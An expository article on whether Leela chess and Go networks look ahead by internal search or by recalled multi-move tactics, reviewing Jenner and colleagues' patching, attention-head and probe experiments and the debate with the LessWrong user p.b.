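# Whether look-ahead in chess and Go networks is search or recalled tactics

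## The networks and how the dispute began

A game-playing neural network looks ahead when it uses information about future moves to choose its present one. Chess programs have traditionally looked ahead by search, in which hand-written code tries out moves, replies and further replies, and compares the resulting positions. Some neural networks now play strong chess and Go without such code. The network takes in a position, runs once from input to output (a forward pass) and returns a probability for every legal move. In 2024 researchers examined the internal values of one of these networks and found traces of moves two turns ahead. Researchers still disagree about what produces those traces.

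On the search reading, the network has learned a general procedure that generates possible lines of play, evaluates where they lead and compares them. This procedure is not limited to one depth or one kind of tactic. On the recall reading, the network has learned a library of multi-move patterns, which are stored configurations of pieces that each signal a known tactic several moves long. The network can then recognise the tactic without working out the line. A "move" in this literature is usually one turn by one player, which chess players call a half-move or ply, so the third move of a line is the first player's second turn.

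### The engine and the network inside it

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine. Its *Overview* describes two parts, a neural network that evaluates positions and a search program that decides which positions to send to the network. The design comes from AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero began with random parameters, learned only from games against itself, and overtook the champion engine Stockfish after four hours of training.

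The network has two main outputs. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, and the value head forecasts the result of the game, in Leela's case as separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Both heads read from a shared body. "Policy network" means that body together with the policy head, without a search program.

The search program uses both outputs to run a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of positions with the current one at the root. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* sets out the loop. The program starts at the root and follows one move after another until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position. The program then carries the value back up the path and updates the running average at every position along it. At each fork it follows the move with the highest score on this formula:

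Q + c · P · √T / (1 + N)

Q is the average value found so far in the positions that follow the move, P is the probability the policy head gave the move, N is the number of visits to the move, T is the number of visits to the position it is played from, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Suppose T is 100 and c is 2. A move with P = 0.5, 79 visits and an average value of 0.10 scores 0.10 + 0.125 = 0.225. A second move with P = 0.1, 4 visits and an average value of 0.05 scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45, so the next visit goes to the second move. When the budget runs out, the engine plays the root move with the most visits.

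The full engine looks ahead by searching a tree of moves, which anyone can inspect. The open question is about the network alone. Leela can also play without the tree, by evaluating only the current position and choosing the move with the highest policy probability. In that mode, the network must compute anything about future moves in a single forward pass through a fixed number of layers.

A Leela policy network plays well on its own. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, cite a bot on the chess site Lichess that used only a Leela policy network and reached blitz and rapid ratings above 2600. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, put a slightly larger Leela network on the same site and recorded lower ratings in October 2026: 2306 at bullet, 2099 at blitz and 2237 at rapid. The two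 sets of ratings are not directly comparable, because the second bot could play only other bots and picked its first five moves partly at random.

Newer networks are stronger. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 191 million parameters that solves 93.5% of 10,000 puzzles with a single evaluation per move. Leela engines that combined networks of this design with search beat Stockfish in several online tournaments.

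People who play at this level calculate, and so do hand-written programs. In an interview that Filan published as *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said the reason for looking inside the network was to find out whether it does something similar or is extremely good at picking moves by rules of thumb.

Training pushes the policy head of these networks to reproduce the share of visits that each move received at the root of the search tree. A network could match that target by running a compressed search of its own or by storing which moves a search tends to favour in which configurations, so the training method does not show which of the two it does.

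### The chess network T82

Most of the chess experiments use a single network, T82-768x15x24h, or T82 for short. The name gives its dimensions: 768 numbers for each square, 15 layers, and 24 attention heads in each layer. Jenner and colleagues report 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues report about 95 million. Its developers trained it on searches guided by an earlier Leela network, not on its own games.

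T82 is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A language model keeps a separate list of numbers for each token, or chunk of text, and T82 keeps one for each of the 64 squares of the board. A square's list starts as an encoding of the piece on it, along with some general facts such as castling rights, and each layer adds its results to the list and rescales it. This running list is called the residual stream. Because every square has its own, a researcher can examine what information the network holds on the square h4 after layer 10, for example. Jenner and colleagues found that information about a move tends to sit on the squares the move involves.

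In each layer, only the attention heads move information from one square to another. The rest of the layer processes each square separately. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information passes from one to the other. That makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per head and about 1.5 million across the network's 360 heads. Researchers label heads by position, so L12H12 is head 12 in layer 12.

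The policy head scores a move using only the source square, where the piece starts, and the target square, where it lands. It computes a score for each of the 4,096 pairings (promotions need extra machinery), discards the illegal moves and turns the remaining scores into probabilities. In a puzzle where White's knight goes to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook then checkmates from h4, the score for the knight move depends only on the final numbers at the knight's starting square and at g6. If the network uses the fact that h4 will be available to the rook, that information has to reach one of those two squares before the last layer. Experimenters therefore know where to look for it and where to block it.

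The original T82 takes the seven preceding positions as input along with the current one, but the artificially altered boards used in the experiments have no real history. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained T82 a little further until it behaved the same with or without the earlier positions. The modified network was as strong as the original, both on their puzzles and in games between the two.

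### Reading what a network holds

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular fact, such as the square where a piece will land two turns later, from the internal numbers of an already trained network. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it, and a powerful enough probe can compute part of the answer itself. Jenner told Filan that the probing result alone would have been suggestive but hard to interpret. As a check, the team trained the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters, where it did far worse.

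Researchers test whether the network uses a piece of information by interfering with it and watching the output. They usually measure the damage in log odds. The odds of a move are its probability divided by the probability of all other moves, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A move with a probability of 50% has odds of 1 and log odds of 0. If an intervention lowers its log odds by 1.5, its odds drop to about 0.22 and its probability to about 18%. The same reduction takes a move from 90% to about 67%. The damage is equal in log odds, although the probability falls by about 32 percentage points in the first case and about 23 in the second.

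### The Go network Leela Zero

Leela Zero is a separate program that plays Go. The Leela Chess Zero project credits it to the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto. Leela Zero follows DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero almost exactly and learns in the same way as the chess networks, with a policy head trained to imitate the results of tree search and a value head trained to predict the winner.

Its body is a convolutional network, which updates each point from the points immediately around it. The largest version has 40 blocks, 256 numbers for each point and about 47 million parameters. Each block makes two updates, each over a three-by-three window, so information can travel at most two points per block in any direction. Stones far apart can therefore affect each other's representations only after several blocks. T82 does not have this limit, because an attention head can link any two squares in a single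 layer.

Leela Zero's input consists of both players' stones in the current position and the seven before it, plus a marker for whose turn it is. It contains nothing about ladders. A ladder is a forced chase that runs diagonally across the board. The attacker threatens capture at every turn, the defender has one way to extend, and a single friendly stone far ahead in the path can save the defender. Many Go programs, including the stronger KataGo, get the outcome of ladders from a separate hand-written routine. If Leela Zero judges a ladder correctly in one forward pass, the network must have learned how.

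### The exchange of June 2024

The dispute began in June 2024, when Jenner and colleagues reported that T82 had learned to look ahead. They used difficult puzzles that have a single best line of play for both sides, called the principal variation. They could read the third move of that line from T82's internal values, and interfering with the information on that move's target square sharply lowered the probability of the correct first move. In the later conference version, they added that the findings extend to the value head.

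They did not claim that T82 looks ahead in every position. They also did not describe what they had found as search, because they had not tested whether the network compares one line with another. In a LessWrong post of the same title, Jenner (2024) strongly suspected that the network does sometimes compare lines, but had only anecdotal evidence.

Some people worry about mesa-optimization, the possibility that training produces a network which itself searches for outputs that score well on an internal objective. They took an interest because a general search procedure inside T82 would be a naturally occurring example of one part of what worries them.

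In a comment on Jenner's post, the LessWrong user p.b. argued that even "look-ahead" might be too strong a term, because a network that had learned to recognise multi-move patterns would produce the same observations. The knight move to g6 shows how that could happen. Early in training, the network would learn that this move is often good when the black king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can swing over to the h-file. Further training would teach it the exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the mate, or a black knight on g2 guards h4. The finished pattern would depend on the state of h4 just as a calculation would, so erasing the information on h4 would spoil the move in either case. For p.b., the difference is how the information came about. A network could find a tactic it had never met in training by calculating, but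 not by recall.

Jenner answered that the two explanations lie on a continuous spectrum. A network might learn the g6 tactic for exactly those squares, or a version that also covers the mirror image, with the king on a8. More generally, it might learn that the pawn on h7 is effectively pinned and so does not really protect g6, which would help with captures by other pieces too. As the patterns become still more general, they gradually become general algorithms. Jenner placed T82 somewhere in the middle and cited the attention heads as a sign that one mechanism serves a broad range of positions.

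That did not satisfy p.b., who said the objection does not need a sharp boundary, only a part of the spectrum that is clearly recognition and would still produce the same measurements. p.b. held that a pattern is still a pattern however broad it becomes, while looking ahead means examining the positions that would arise, which works even for a mating combination the network has never been shown. By then both thought they were talking past each other.

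On the narrow point, p.b. has the stronger argument. Any method that gets the knight move right for the right reasons must depend on h4, so the dependence cannot show which method the network uses. Jenner's appeal to shared mechanisms is harder to dismiss. If the network stored separate tactics, there would be no reason to expect the same few heads to matter across many unrelated ones, and experiments can measure how widely a head is used.

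## What search and recall each predict

Supporters of either reading can explain almost any result if they can adjust the reading afterwards. Those who favour search can explain a failure by saying that the search is shallow and runs only in some positions, and those who favour recall can explain a success by saying that the pattern was broader than it looked. To test the readings, researchers have to decide beforehand what each kind of network would compute. The knight sacrifice on g6 is simple enough for them to do this move by move.

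### Two ways to find the knight move

In Jenner and colleagues' running example, a chess puzzle, the black king is on h8 and a black pawn is on h7. White has a queen that covers g8, a knight that can reach g6 and a rook on d4. White moves the knight to g6, giving check. The king cannot move to g8, so Black's only legal reply is to take the knight with the h7 pawn. That opens the h-file, and the rook moves to h4, giving checkmate.

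A searching network would do something like this in a single forward pass:

1. It generates a few candidate first moves, say the knight to g6 and the rook straight to h4.
2. It represents the board after the knight move and finds the pawn capture as the only reply.
3. It represents the board after the capture, with the h-file open.
4. It generates White's next moves from that board and evaluates the rook move. The king has no escape, and no black piece can take the rook or block the file, so the line ends in a win.
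5. It carries the win back to the knight move and compares it with the other candidate. If the rook goes to h4 at once, the pawn on h7 still shields the king and White has no mate. The knight move gets the higher probability.

The same steps would work for a different piece, for a king in the other corner, or for a line that traps a queen.

A recalling network would detect facts about the current board: the black king is on h8, the pawn is on h7, White covers g8, the knight can reach g6, a rook can reach h4, and no black piece guards h4 or can drop back to h6. A later layer would raise the knight move's score if enough of these facts held. The network would never represent the board after the capture or evaluate a final position. Some people play this way too. In a blitz game, the LessWrong user p.b. would play the knight move instantly, after checking the pattern's conditions but without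 looking ahead.

Look-ahead in the broad sense does not distinguish the searching network from the recalling one. Jenner told Filan that the team would ideally have found a clear search tree, but settled for this broader standard. The recalling network arguably meets it, because its pattern includes the rook's move to h4 and its choice depends on that move. Only the searching network also evaluates the resulting positions and compares lines. A multi-move pattern is reliable only to the extent that training has taught the network when it applies.

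Suppose Black also has a bishop on d2 that can block the mate by retreating to h6, and the network was never trained on a blocked mate of this kind. The recalling network may well have a general circuit that detects that a bishop on d2 can reach h6. But as p.b. pointed out, that circuit does not help, because nothing connects it to the score of the knight move. The searching network would find the bishop's reply at step 4, while evaluating the rook move, and lower its estimate of the whole line.

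### Whether training would pare the patterns away

In a later exchange with Jenner, p.b. also argued that an algorithm needs fewer examples and less storage than a library of patterns, because it can handle new inputs. A library improves only by growing, since each tactic has its own conditions and exceptions, and the network needs many examples to learn them. If training pushed a network from patterns towards an algorithm, much of its stored knowledge should therefore become redundant after some turning point, and the network should discard it. p.b. noted that this happens in small networks on toy tasks, but thinks it does not happen in Leela.

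The toy-task effect is called grokking. A network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, then much later starts getting the new ones right too. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) divides the process into three phases, in a network that learned modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of remainders). The network memorised for the first 1,400 passes through its training data. From then until about pass 9,400, it built a circuit that calculates the answer by a Fourier method, but it did not visibly improve on new examples. By pass 14,000 it had lost most of the memorised solution, and both the sum of its squared weights and its error on new examples had dropped sharply.

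Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the shift from memorising to generalising to weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters. The penalty favours circuits that produce strong outputs from small parameters. A memorising circuit must store more for nearly every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while a general circuit handles new examples unchanged and stays equally efficient. Above a critical training-set size, the general circuit is more efficient, and training shifts the network towards it.

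Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, arrive at a similar crossover from a different direction. They asked when training would produce a network that itself searches, and they used chess as an example of a task with a vast range of positions and one general strategy, tree search guided by rules of thumb. In their toy model, training has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of policies still in play. It can spend f(x) of them on building a search that contributes x bits each time the network runs, and it divides the rest among N situations that each need their own policy. Each situation then receives:

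(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000, and building search uses 100 of it but adds 10 bits for each situation. With 5 situations, training gives each one 200 bits without search and 190 with it. With 50 situations, training gives each one 20 bits without search and 28 with it, so search is better.

The pressure to replace a library of tactics is weaker in chess than in modular arithmetic, where each memorised answer covers one sum. One tactic, such as the g6 sacrifice, covers a great many positions, so the library grows much more slowly than the number of positions in the training data. Chess has far more than 50 positions, so both arguments seem to predict that p.b.'s turning point would come, but the toy model assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy.

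A fixed number of layers also leaves little room for search. If each side has about 30 legal moves per turn, there are 27,000 possible lines of three moves and about 24 million of five. A search inside T82's 15 layers could follow only a small fraction of those lines, and it would need stored knowledge to choose them and judge their final positions. Hubinger and colleagues expected a limit on running time to favour rules of thumb worked out during training over search at the moment of use.

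The complete Leela engine searches but still relies on a large network to guide the search, so search is compatible with a large store of patterns. Adding search does let an engine reach a given strength with a weaker network, so p.b. is right that search can replace some knowledge. The replacement can also be partial. Near the critical size, Varma and colleagues obtained a network in which memorising and general circuits apparently coexisted, and its accuracy on new examples levelled off at 83%. If Leela never went through a clean-up phase, that would be evidence against a search procedure that had largely replaced the patterns, but hardly any evidence against one that works alongside them.

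### A disagreement partly about words

Jenner's natural spectrum runs from a literal look-up table, which stores a move for every position, to a brute-force tree search with no rules of thumb. Storage starts to fall as soon as an algorithm departs from the look-up table, so Jenner does not see p.b.'s turning point in the middle. The spectrum is only a way of arranging possible algorithms, and Jenner does not expect training to move a network along it. Leela is far from both ends, and Jenner finds it hard to place more exactly. On p.b.'s terms, Jenner would probably also put Leela below the turning point, with most of its parameters storing knowledge and patterns.

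Jenner's idea of a continuum also applies to the bishop on d2. Suppose the training data contain a single theme, a bishop dropping back to h6 to block a rook's mate from h4. A network might learn only that case, or it might also handle rook mates anywhere on the h-file, all rook mates, mates by a bishop, or even a rook that traps a queen without any mate. Recognition doesn't obviously become calculation at any of these steps, and p.b. counted them all as recognition.

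Jenner and p.b. disagree less about Leela as a whole than their argument suggests. Jenner finds it plausible that only a small part of the network's strength comes from look-ahead. p.b. thinks we can rule out that a substantial part comes from deliberate calculation, which Jenner considers too strong. They also struggled to find an experiment whose result they would predict differently. p.b. proposed retraining the network on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to checkmate one of the kings. A general look-ahead procedure should adapt quickly, while ordinary tactics would be useless. Jenner also expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a network trained from scratch, but mainly by reusing something closer to pattern recognition, so fast learning would not have settled their disagreement.

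Another of p.b.'s thought experiments came closer to giving different predictions. In it, a network learns both to choose the best move and to predict whether the position contains a forced mate. One tactical theme is left out of the mate-prediction examples only, so the network still learns to play the right moves. A network that looks ahead could follow its own moves to the end and recognise the mate. One that relies on patterns has never seen this theme labelled as a mate, and p.b. expected it to fail almost every time. Jenner expected success if the theme was narrow, but was less sure about a broad one such as all back-rank mates, in which a rook or queen mates a king on its home row. Jenner also thought the result would depend on how much computation the two predictions share.

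The dispute becomes testable when it is about how far a skill learned on one tactic carries over to another, and about the separate operations that make up a search. Measurements of Leela can't settle whether a very broad pattern should be called an "algorithm", because that depends on how the word is defined.

### Mechanisms in between

Several plausible mechanisms have some of the properties of search and lack others. For example, a network could have general, reusable circuits for "this rook can reach that square", "this king has no escape" and "this piece can block", and combine them freely. It would solve mates it had never seen, including some with unusual defenders, without representing the board after the pawn capture. It would generalise widely across tactics of one length but might fail on a line two moves longer.

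A network could also apply one fixed step several times. In the g6 puzzle, the step would carry information from h4, where the third move lands, to g6, where the first move lands. In a longer line, the same step could carry information from the fifth move to the third, and then from the third to the first. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, suspects that T82 has a similar mechanism that links moves 1 and 3, 3 and 5, and 5 and 7. Such a network would look further ahead than any stored tactic without comparing alternative lines. A commenter on the LessWrong post by Jenner and colleagues noted that the architecture makes this hard to learn, because the layers do not share weights and each layer that performs the step must learn it separately. Cruz describes the result as general pattern-matching, and acknowledges that the experiments cannot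 distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

A third possibility is that the network checks a single line. It computes what happens after the knight move, plays the move if the line wins, and otherwise plays one that generally looks safe. Jenner and colleagues gave this as an example of look-ahead that arguably falls short of search. The network might also build the line backwards. The rook on h4 would give mate if the h7 pawn were gone, so the network finds a move that drags the pawn away. Jenner told Filan that the team's experiments do not distinguish working backwards from trying out first moves and judging the follow-ups.

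### Where the predictions part

Breadth, depth and comparison can therefore occur separately, so each needs its own test. Some of the tests also rule out less than they seem to. Interfering with h4 can rule out only a network that picks the knight move for its immediate features, such as attacking two pieces at once.

If White has two winning first moves and an experimenter damages the information behind one of them, the other will gain probability even if the network recalls each as an independent pattern, because the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to one. The raw score of the undamaged move, or the output of the value head, would be better evidence of comparison. A network that compares lines should still predict a win while one winning line is intact, and stop doing so when both are damaged.

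Agreement between a network's move and its forecast of the result doesn't prove that it searched. A network that plays the knight to g6 because it has calculated the mate should also forecast a win, but a familiar pattern can produce the same move and forecast, since most of the games in which it occurred were won. Disagreement doesn't prove recall either, because later layers can override a solution that the network has already found, as Sandmann and colleagues report for T82.

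The predictions below assume that a network relies almost entirely on either search or recall. A network that uses both could match the search column in some rows and the recall column in others.

| Test | Search predicts | Recall predicts | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal use of future moves | Damage to the information on h4 lowers the probability of the knight move | The same, because the pattern includes h4 | Complete; the test cannot decide |
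| Dependence on the type of tactic | The same components matter for sacrifices, mates and quiet wins of material | Different tactics rely on different components | Partial; patterns can share parts, and a search can use specialised ones |
| Reach in depth | The same mechanism extends to later moves until the layers run out | Reach ends with the length of tactics common in training, since nearly every deep combination is new | Partial; both predict weaker effects at greater depth |
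| Comparison of alternatives | The network evaluates several lines, and its forecast stays high while one of them wins | Each pattern supports its own move independently | Large if researchers measure only move probabilities; smaller for raw scores and forecasts |
| Unfamiliar positions | Success depends mainly on the length and breadth of the line | Success depends on similarity to tactics in the training games | Partial; broad patterns transfer to near relatives, and a search guided by learned knowledge also weakens in strange positions |
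| Agreement between move and forecast | A correct move found by calculation comes with a forecast of a win | The move can be right while the forecast is lukewarm | Large for familiar tactics; disagreement can also come from a late override |

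## Testing whether future moves are represented and used

Jenner and colleagues designed their 2024 experiments to test whether T82 uses future moves at all, or picks its first move only for that move's immediate effect on the board. A network that searches and one that recalls tactics would both pass this test. Later researchers have reused the team's puzzles and methods.

### Choosing the positions

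The experiments start with 900,000 tactical puzzles on the chess site Lichess, which software extracted from human games. In each puzzle, the player to move has an advantage that only one move preserves. The principal variation is at least three moves long, counting both players' moves, so the player usually has to find two moves and sometimes more. The team applied three filters to remove unsuitable puzzles.

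One filter uses a much weaker network, Little Demon 2, a convolutional network with 390,000 parameters. The team removed any puzzle in which Little Demon 2 gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the principal variation. Many Lichess puzzles can be solved from simple cues, and this filter removes most of them. Jenner has said that the results were noisy before the team added the filter and became cleaner immediately afterward. Lichess rates its puzzles by how well people do on them, but the team wanted puzzles that are hard for neural networks. The drawback is that T82 has about 280 times as many parameters as Little Demon 2, so it has more capacity both to calculate and to store patterns. A puzzle that T82 solves and Little Demon 2 fails may therefore require more calculation or more stored patterns.

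T82 also had to assign a probability of at least 50% to each of the player's moves. The experiments look for one particular continuation, and the experimenters know which one to look for when T82 solves the puzzle. When T82 fails, it may be representing any of many wrong lines. Because the experiments used only solved puzzles, the results cannot show how often T82 represents the right line but plays something else, so Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the tests on puzzles that T82 gets wrong.

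The last filter kept only positions where Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50%. If the opponent had several reasonable replies, the third move would depend on which one they chose, so it would be hard to predict from the starting position. But this filter removes the positions where a player most needs to compare replies. It also favours tactics that are easy to store, because a forced line has no branches to remember.

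About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set. Sandmann and colleagues applied the same criteria and got 23,601. The original team chose its thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them based on later results. None of the filters uses T82's internal values, so they do not select directly for signs of look-ahead.

Filtering changed the mix of tactics. The first two moves land on the same square in 47% of the original puzzles and 83% of the filtered ones, so the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. Jenner and colleagues suggest that many of these puzzles are sacrifices, which may be especially hard for the weak network. The filter on replies may also raise the share, since taking an offered piece is an obvious reply. The effects in the experiments are generally stronger when the two moves land on the same square, so averages over the whole set mostly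 describe this kind of tactic. They are weak evidence about ordinary positions, where, in Jenner's experience, the same mechanisms are much less common.

### Altering the boards

For each puzzle, the team needed a second, almost identical board on which the correct move no longer works. In the g6 puzzle, the altered square is h6, where any piece would stand between the rook on h4 and the black king and prevent the mate.

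A program finds such boards automatically:

1. It generates every legal board that differs from the original by one added pawn, one removed pawn, or one other piece moved to an empty square. There are usually a few hundred.
2. It keeps the boards on which T82 gives the original best move less than 10%.
3. It discards boards on which Little Demon 2's log odds for that move fall by more than 0.2. If Little Demon 2 originally gave the move 10%, it must still give it at least 8.3%.
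4. It discards boards that are much better for the player, meaning that T82's forecast probability of a win minus that of a loss rises by more than 0.1. On such a board, the enemy queen may be standing where the player can simply take it.
5. From the remaining boards, it picks the one that changes Little Demon 2's probabilities for all moves the least.

The second board differs only slightly from the first, because with an unrelated position almost everything would differ and most of the network would seem important. The limit on Little Demon 2's reaction also excludes changes that spoil the move for obvious reasons, such as an enemy pawn that attacks the square where the first piece lands.

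The changes that pass tend to spoil the move later in the line, as the piece on h6 does. This makes the experiments sensitive to information about later moves, but a large effect doesn't show that this information matters more than simpler considerations. Those may contribute just as much to T82's choice, and a change that leaves them alone will not reveal their contribution. The program also keeps only changes that strongly affect T82's choice, which guarantees a large effect somewhere in the network, so the experiment's main finding is where that effect appears.

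### Patching one square at a time

Activation patching copies internal values from one forward pass into another. The team ran T82 on the altered board and saved its internal values. They then ran it on the original board, replaced the 768 numbers for one square after one layer with the saved ones, and let the remaining layers run. With 64 squares and 15 layers, each puzzle allows 960 such replacements. If the correct move loses probability, the original numbers held information that T82 used to choose that move and that differed between the two boards.

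Jenner and colleagues tested whether the values from the original board are necessary for the network to choose the correct move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), a tutorial on these methods, contrasts this test with copying values in the other direction, from the original board into a run on the altered one, which would test whether those values are sufficient to restore the correct move.

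The policy head computes a move's score from its source and target squares, so the team guessed that T82 might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

In the g6 puzzle, the most important square is h6, the altered square, in an early layer. By layer 10 it is h4, where the rook will land two turns later, and near the end it is g6, where the knight lands. The averages over all the puzzles follow the same order. The team expected the effects at h6 and g6, but nothing in the architecture singles out h4. Early differences have to start at h6 because the inputs differ only there, and the policy head reads the knight move's score partly from g6.

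When the team patched the third move's target square in layer 10, the correct move lost 1.88 in log odds on average, with an error margin of 0.04. For comparison, the team took the strongest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than that square, the altered square and the first move's target. These maximum effects averaged 0.55. The comparison is strict because the strongest square can differ from puzzle to puzzle, while the third move's target is always chosen by the same rule.

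Suppose T82 gives the knight move 80% on the original board. The odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A log-odds reduction of 1.88 multiplies the odds by e^−1.88, or about 0.153:

4 × 0.153 = 0.61, and 0.61 / 1.61 = 38%

A reduction of 0.55 multiplies them by about 0.577:

4 × 0.577 = 2.31, and 2.31 / 3.31 = 70%

A patch of average strength at h4 could therefore stop the knight move from being T82's first choice, while one at the other square with the largest effect would not. If the knight move started at a probability of 50%, the h4 patch would lower it to 13% and the other patch would lower it to 37%.

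A heuristic about the present layout can hardly explain the effect at h4. The knight neither starts nor lands there, and the square matters to the tactic only because of the rook's later mate. A general feature of the square, such as being close to a king, also seems an unlikely explanation, because other squares should then often be just as important. The strongest effect among the other 61 squares was less than a third of the effect at h4.

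A multi-move pattern would easily explain this result. T82 could check at h4 that a rook can reach that square and that h6 is empty, then pass the result to g6. The important square would then change from h6 to h4 to g6, as it does in the experiment.

The squares of the second move had no comparable effect. The team suggests two possible reasons: the opponent's reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, and losing information about the best reply would not lower T82's rating of the first move. The missing effect seems to count slightly against a search that works through the line one board at a time, since such a search should depend on the pawn leaving h7. But Cruz points out that patching can miss effects spread over several components, and found with probes that T82 does hold some information about the opponent's moves. The team does not know why target squares matter so much more than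 source squares.

### A head that links the third move to the first

To find out which attention heads carry the relevant information between squares, the team patched the output of each of T82's 360 heads, one at a time. Patching L12H12 had a much larger average effect than patching any other head. Vasil Georgiev, one of the researchers, noticed this head first and guessed that it carries information from the target square of the third move to that of the first.

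In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 weights is the one that sends information from the third move's target to the first move's target. When the team set only that weight to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

The timing fits the patching results. The third move's target square is important in layers 10 and 11, and after layer 12 the first move's target square becomes important instead. Jenner and colleagues describe L12H12 as moving information "backward in time" because it moves information from a later move's square to an earlier move's square, although all of this happens within a single forward pass.

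A single number out of roughly 1.5 million would not normally have such an effect. Still, the loss was smaller than 1.5 in most of the puzzles. Other heads may carry the same information, so that blocking one path has little effect on T82. The importance of L12H12 also depends on the type of tactic.

If T82 judged first moves by the current position alone, we would not expect a special connection between the landing squares of the first and third moves. A search would need this connection to carry information back to g6 that the line ends in mate. A stored pattern would also need it, to carry information that the rook's path is clear. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two possibilities. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* explains that attention weights show where a head gets its information but not what it computes from it.

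The same head makes this kind of connection in nearly three out of ten puzzles, which supports Jenner's view that T82 has mechanisms that serve many positions. However, most of these puzzles begin with a piece moving and the opponent immediately capturing it, so the head may serve only one broad family of tactics.

### Heads that follow a piece's legal moves

L12H12 connects a later move to an earlier one. T82 also has heads whose attention follows how a particular piece moves. In a knight head, each square exchanges information mainly with the squares a knight's move away. The team identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads by inspecting example positions. These heads are spread fairly evenly over the layers and make up more than a fifth of all the heads in the network.

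The team left out kings, pawns and queens. The puzzles contain too few king moves to study king heads well. Pawns capture differently from how they move, and T82 apparently has different heads for each. It has at most a few queen heads, perhaps because it handles queens by combining its rook and bishop heads.

If T82 computes what a piece will do after the third move, these heads would be a natural way to do so. The rook heads would connect h4 to the squares a rook there would attack, even though the rook is still on d4. To test this, the team selected the heads that match the piece making the third move and blocked all the information they send out of that move's target square, except to the square the piece comes from, so that T82 could still represent the move itself. In the g6 puzzle, this would mean blocking everything the rook heads send out of h4 except to d4.

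The g6 puzzle only illustrates the method, because it ends with the third move. The team ran this experiment on longer puzzles, in which the third move has further consequences to work out. In 60% of those puzzles, the block lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5. Applying the same block in the heads for other piece types, or on a random square, had little effect.

These controls make the result hard to explain by the current position. If T82 used only the rook's current attacks, it would need the rook's lines from d4. But the damage comes from cutting the rook's lines from a square it has not reached yet, and cutting bishop or knight lines from that square does not have the same effect.

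The 60% is not directly comparable with the 10% for L12H12, because this intervention is much larger. For a rook move, it removes 63 weights in each of 29 heads, or 1,827 in total. It is also less specific than it looks, because it blocks the link between the third move's target square and the first move's whenever the piece could move directly between them. Some of the damage in those puzzles may come from losing that link rather than from losing the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues add that these heads probably also do many simpler jobs unrelated to look-ahead.

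A network that recalled tactics would need the same heads, because its pattern for the g6 mate has to include which squares a rook on h4 would cover and whether anything blocks the rook. The experiment is good evidence that T82 has such reusable parts, but it does not test whether T82 can combine them freely in a new position.

### Reading the third move with a probe

The patching and blocking experiments show that the third move's target square is important, but not that T82 marks it as the place where the third move will land. The team trained a probe to find out. It starts from the first move's target square, which the experimenters can get from T82's output, and gives every square y on the board a score:

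score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1)

Here h_y stands for the 768 numbers T82 holds for square y after a given layer, and h_1 for the 768 numbers at the first move's target. U and V are tables of learned parameters that each reduce 768 numbers to 32. The dot means multiplying the two sets of 32 numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns the 64 scores into probabilities:

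Pr(y) = e^score(y) / (sum of e^score over all 64 squares)

Researchers call this a bilinear probe because the score is linear in the numbers for each of the two squares. The team copied this form from L12H12, which computes part of its attention weights in the same way. A second bilinear probe predicts the piece's starting square, given the square where it lands.

The team trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the remaining 30%. Accuracy in predicting the third move's target square mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. This figure is for the target square, although the abstract describes it as predicting the move. Probes trained on a copy of T82 with random parameters reached 15%.

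Random guessing among 64 squares would give 1.6%, so a probe that reaches 15% on an untrained network is evidently learning something from the positions of the pieces and the regularities of the puzzles. The rise from 15% to 92% has to come from what T82 learned in training, but some of it may not come from a representation of the third move. Any well-trained chess network computes which squares each side attacks and where each piece can go. A probe might combine such facts into a good guess about the third move even if T82 never does. The probe is too simple to do much of this, but a trained network that is poor at tactics would have been a more demanding control than an untrained one.

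The probe also does not show that T82 uses the information. Jenner told Filan that removing the probe's direction from T82's internal values often harms its play, but so do random changes of other kinds. The team had no result in which adding information from the probe made T82 choose a different move. The evidence that T82 uses the third move therefore comes from the patching and blocking experiments, which do not depend on the probe.

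We would not expect a network that chose the knight move for its immediate features to link g6 with h4 in a form that such a simple probe can read. Storing the tactic would explain the link, since the rook's landing square is part of the pattern. The probe's training and test puzzles also come from the same filtered set, with the same mix of tactics, so the probe's accuracy does not show that T82 would represent the third move of a tactic it had never encountered.

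### The preprint and the conference version

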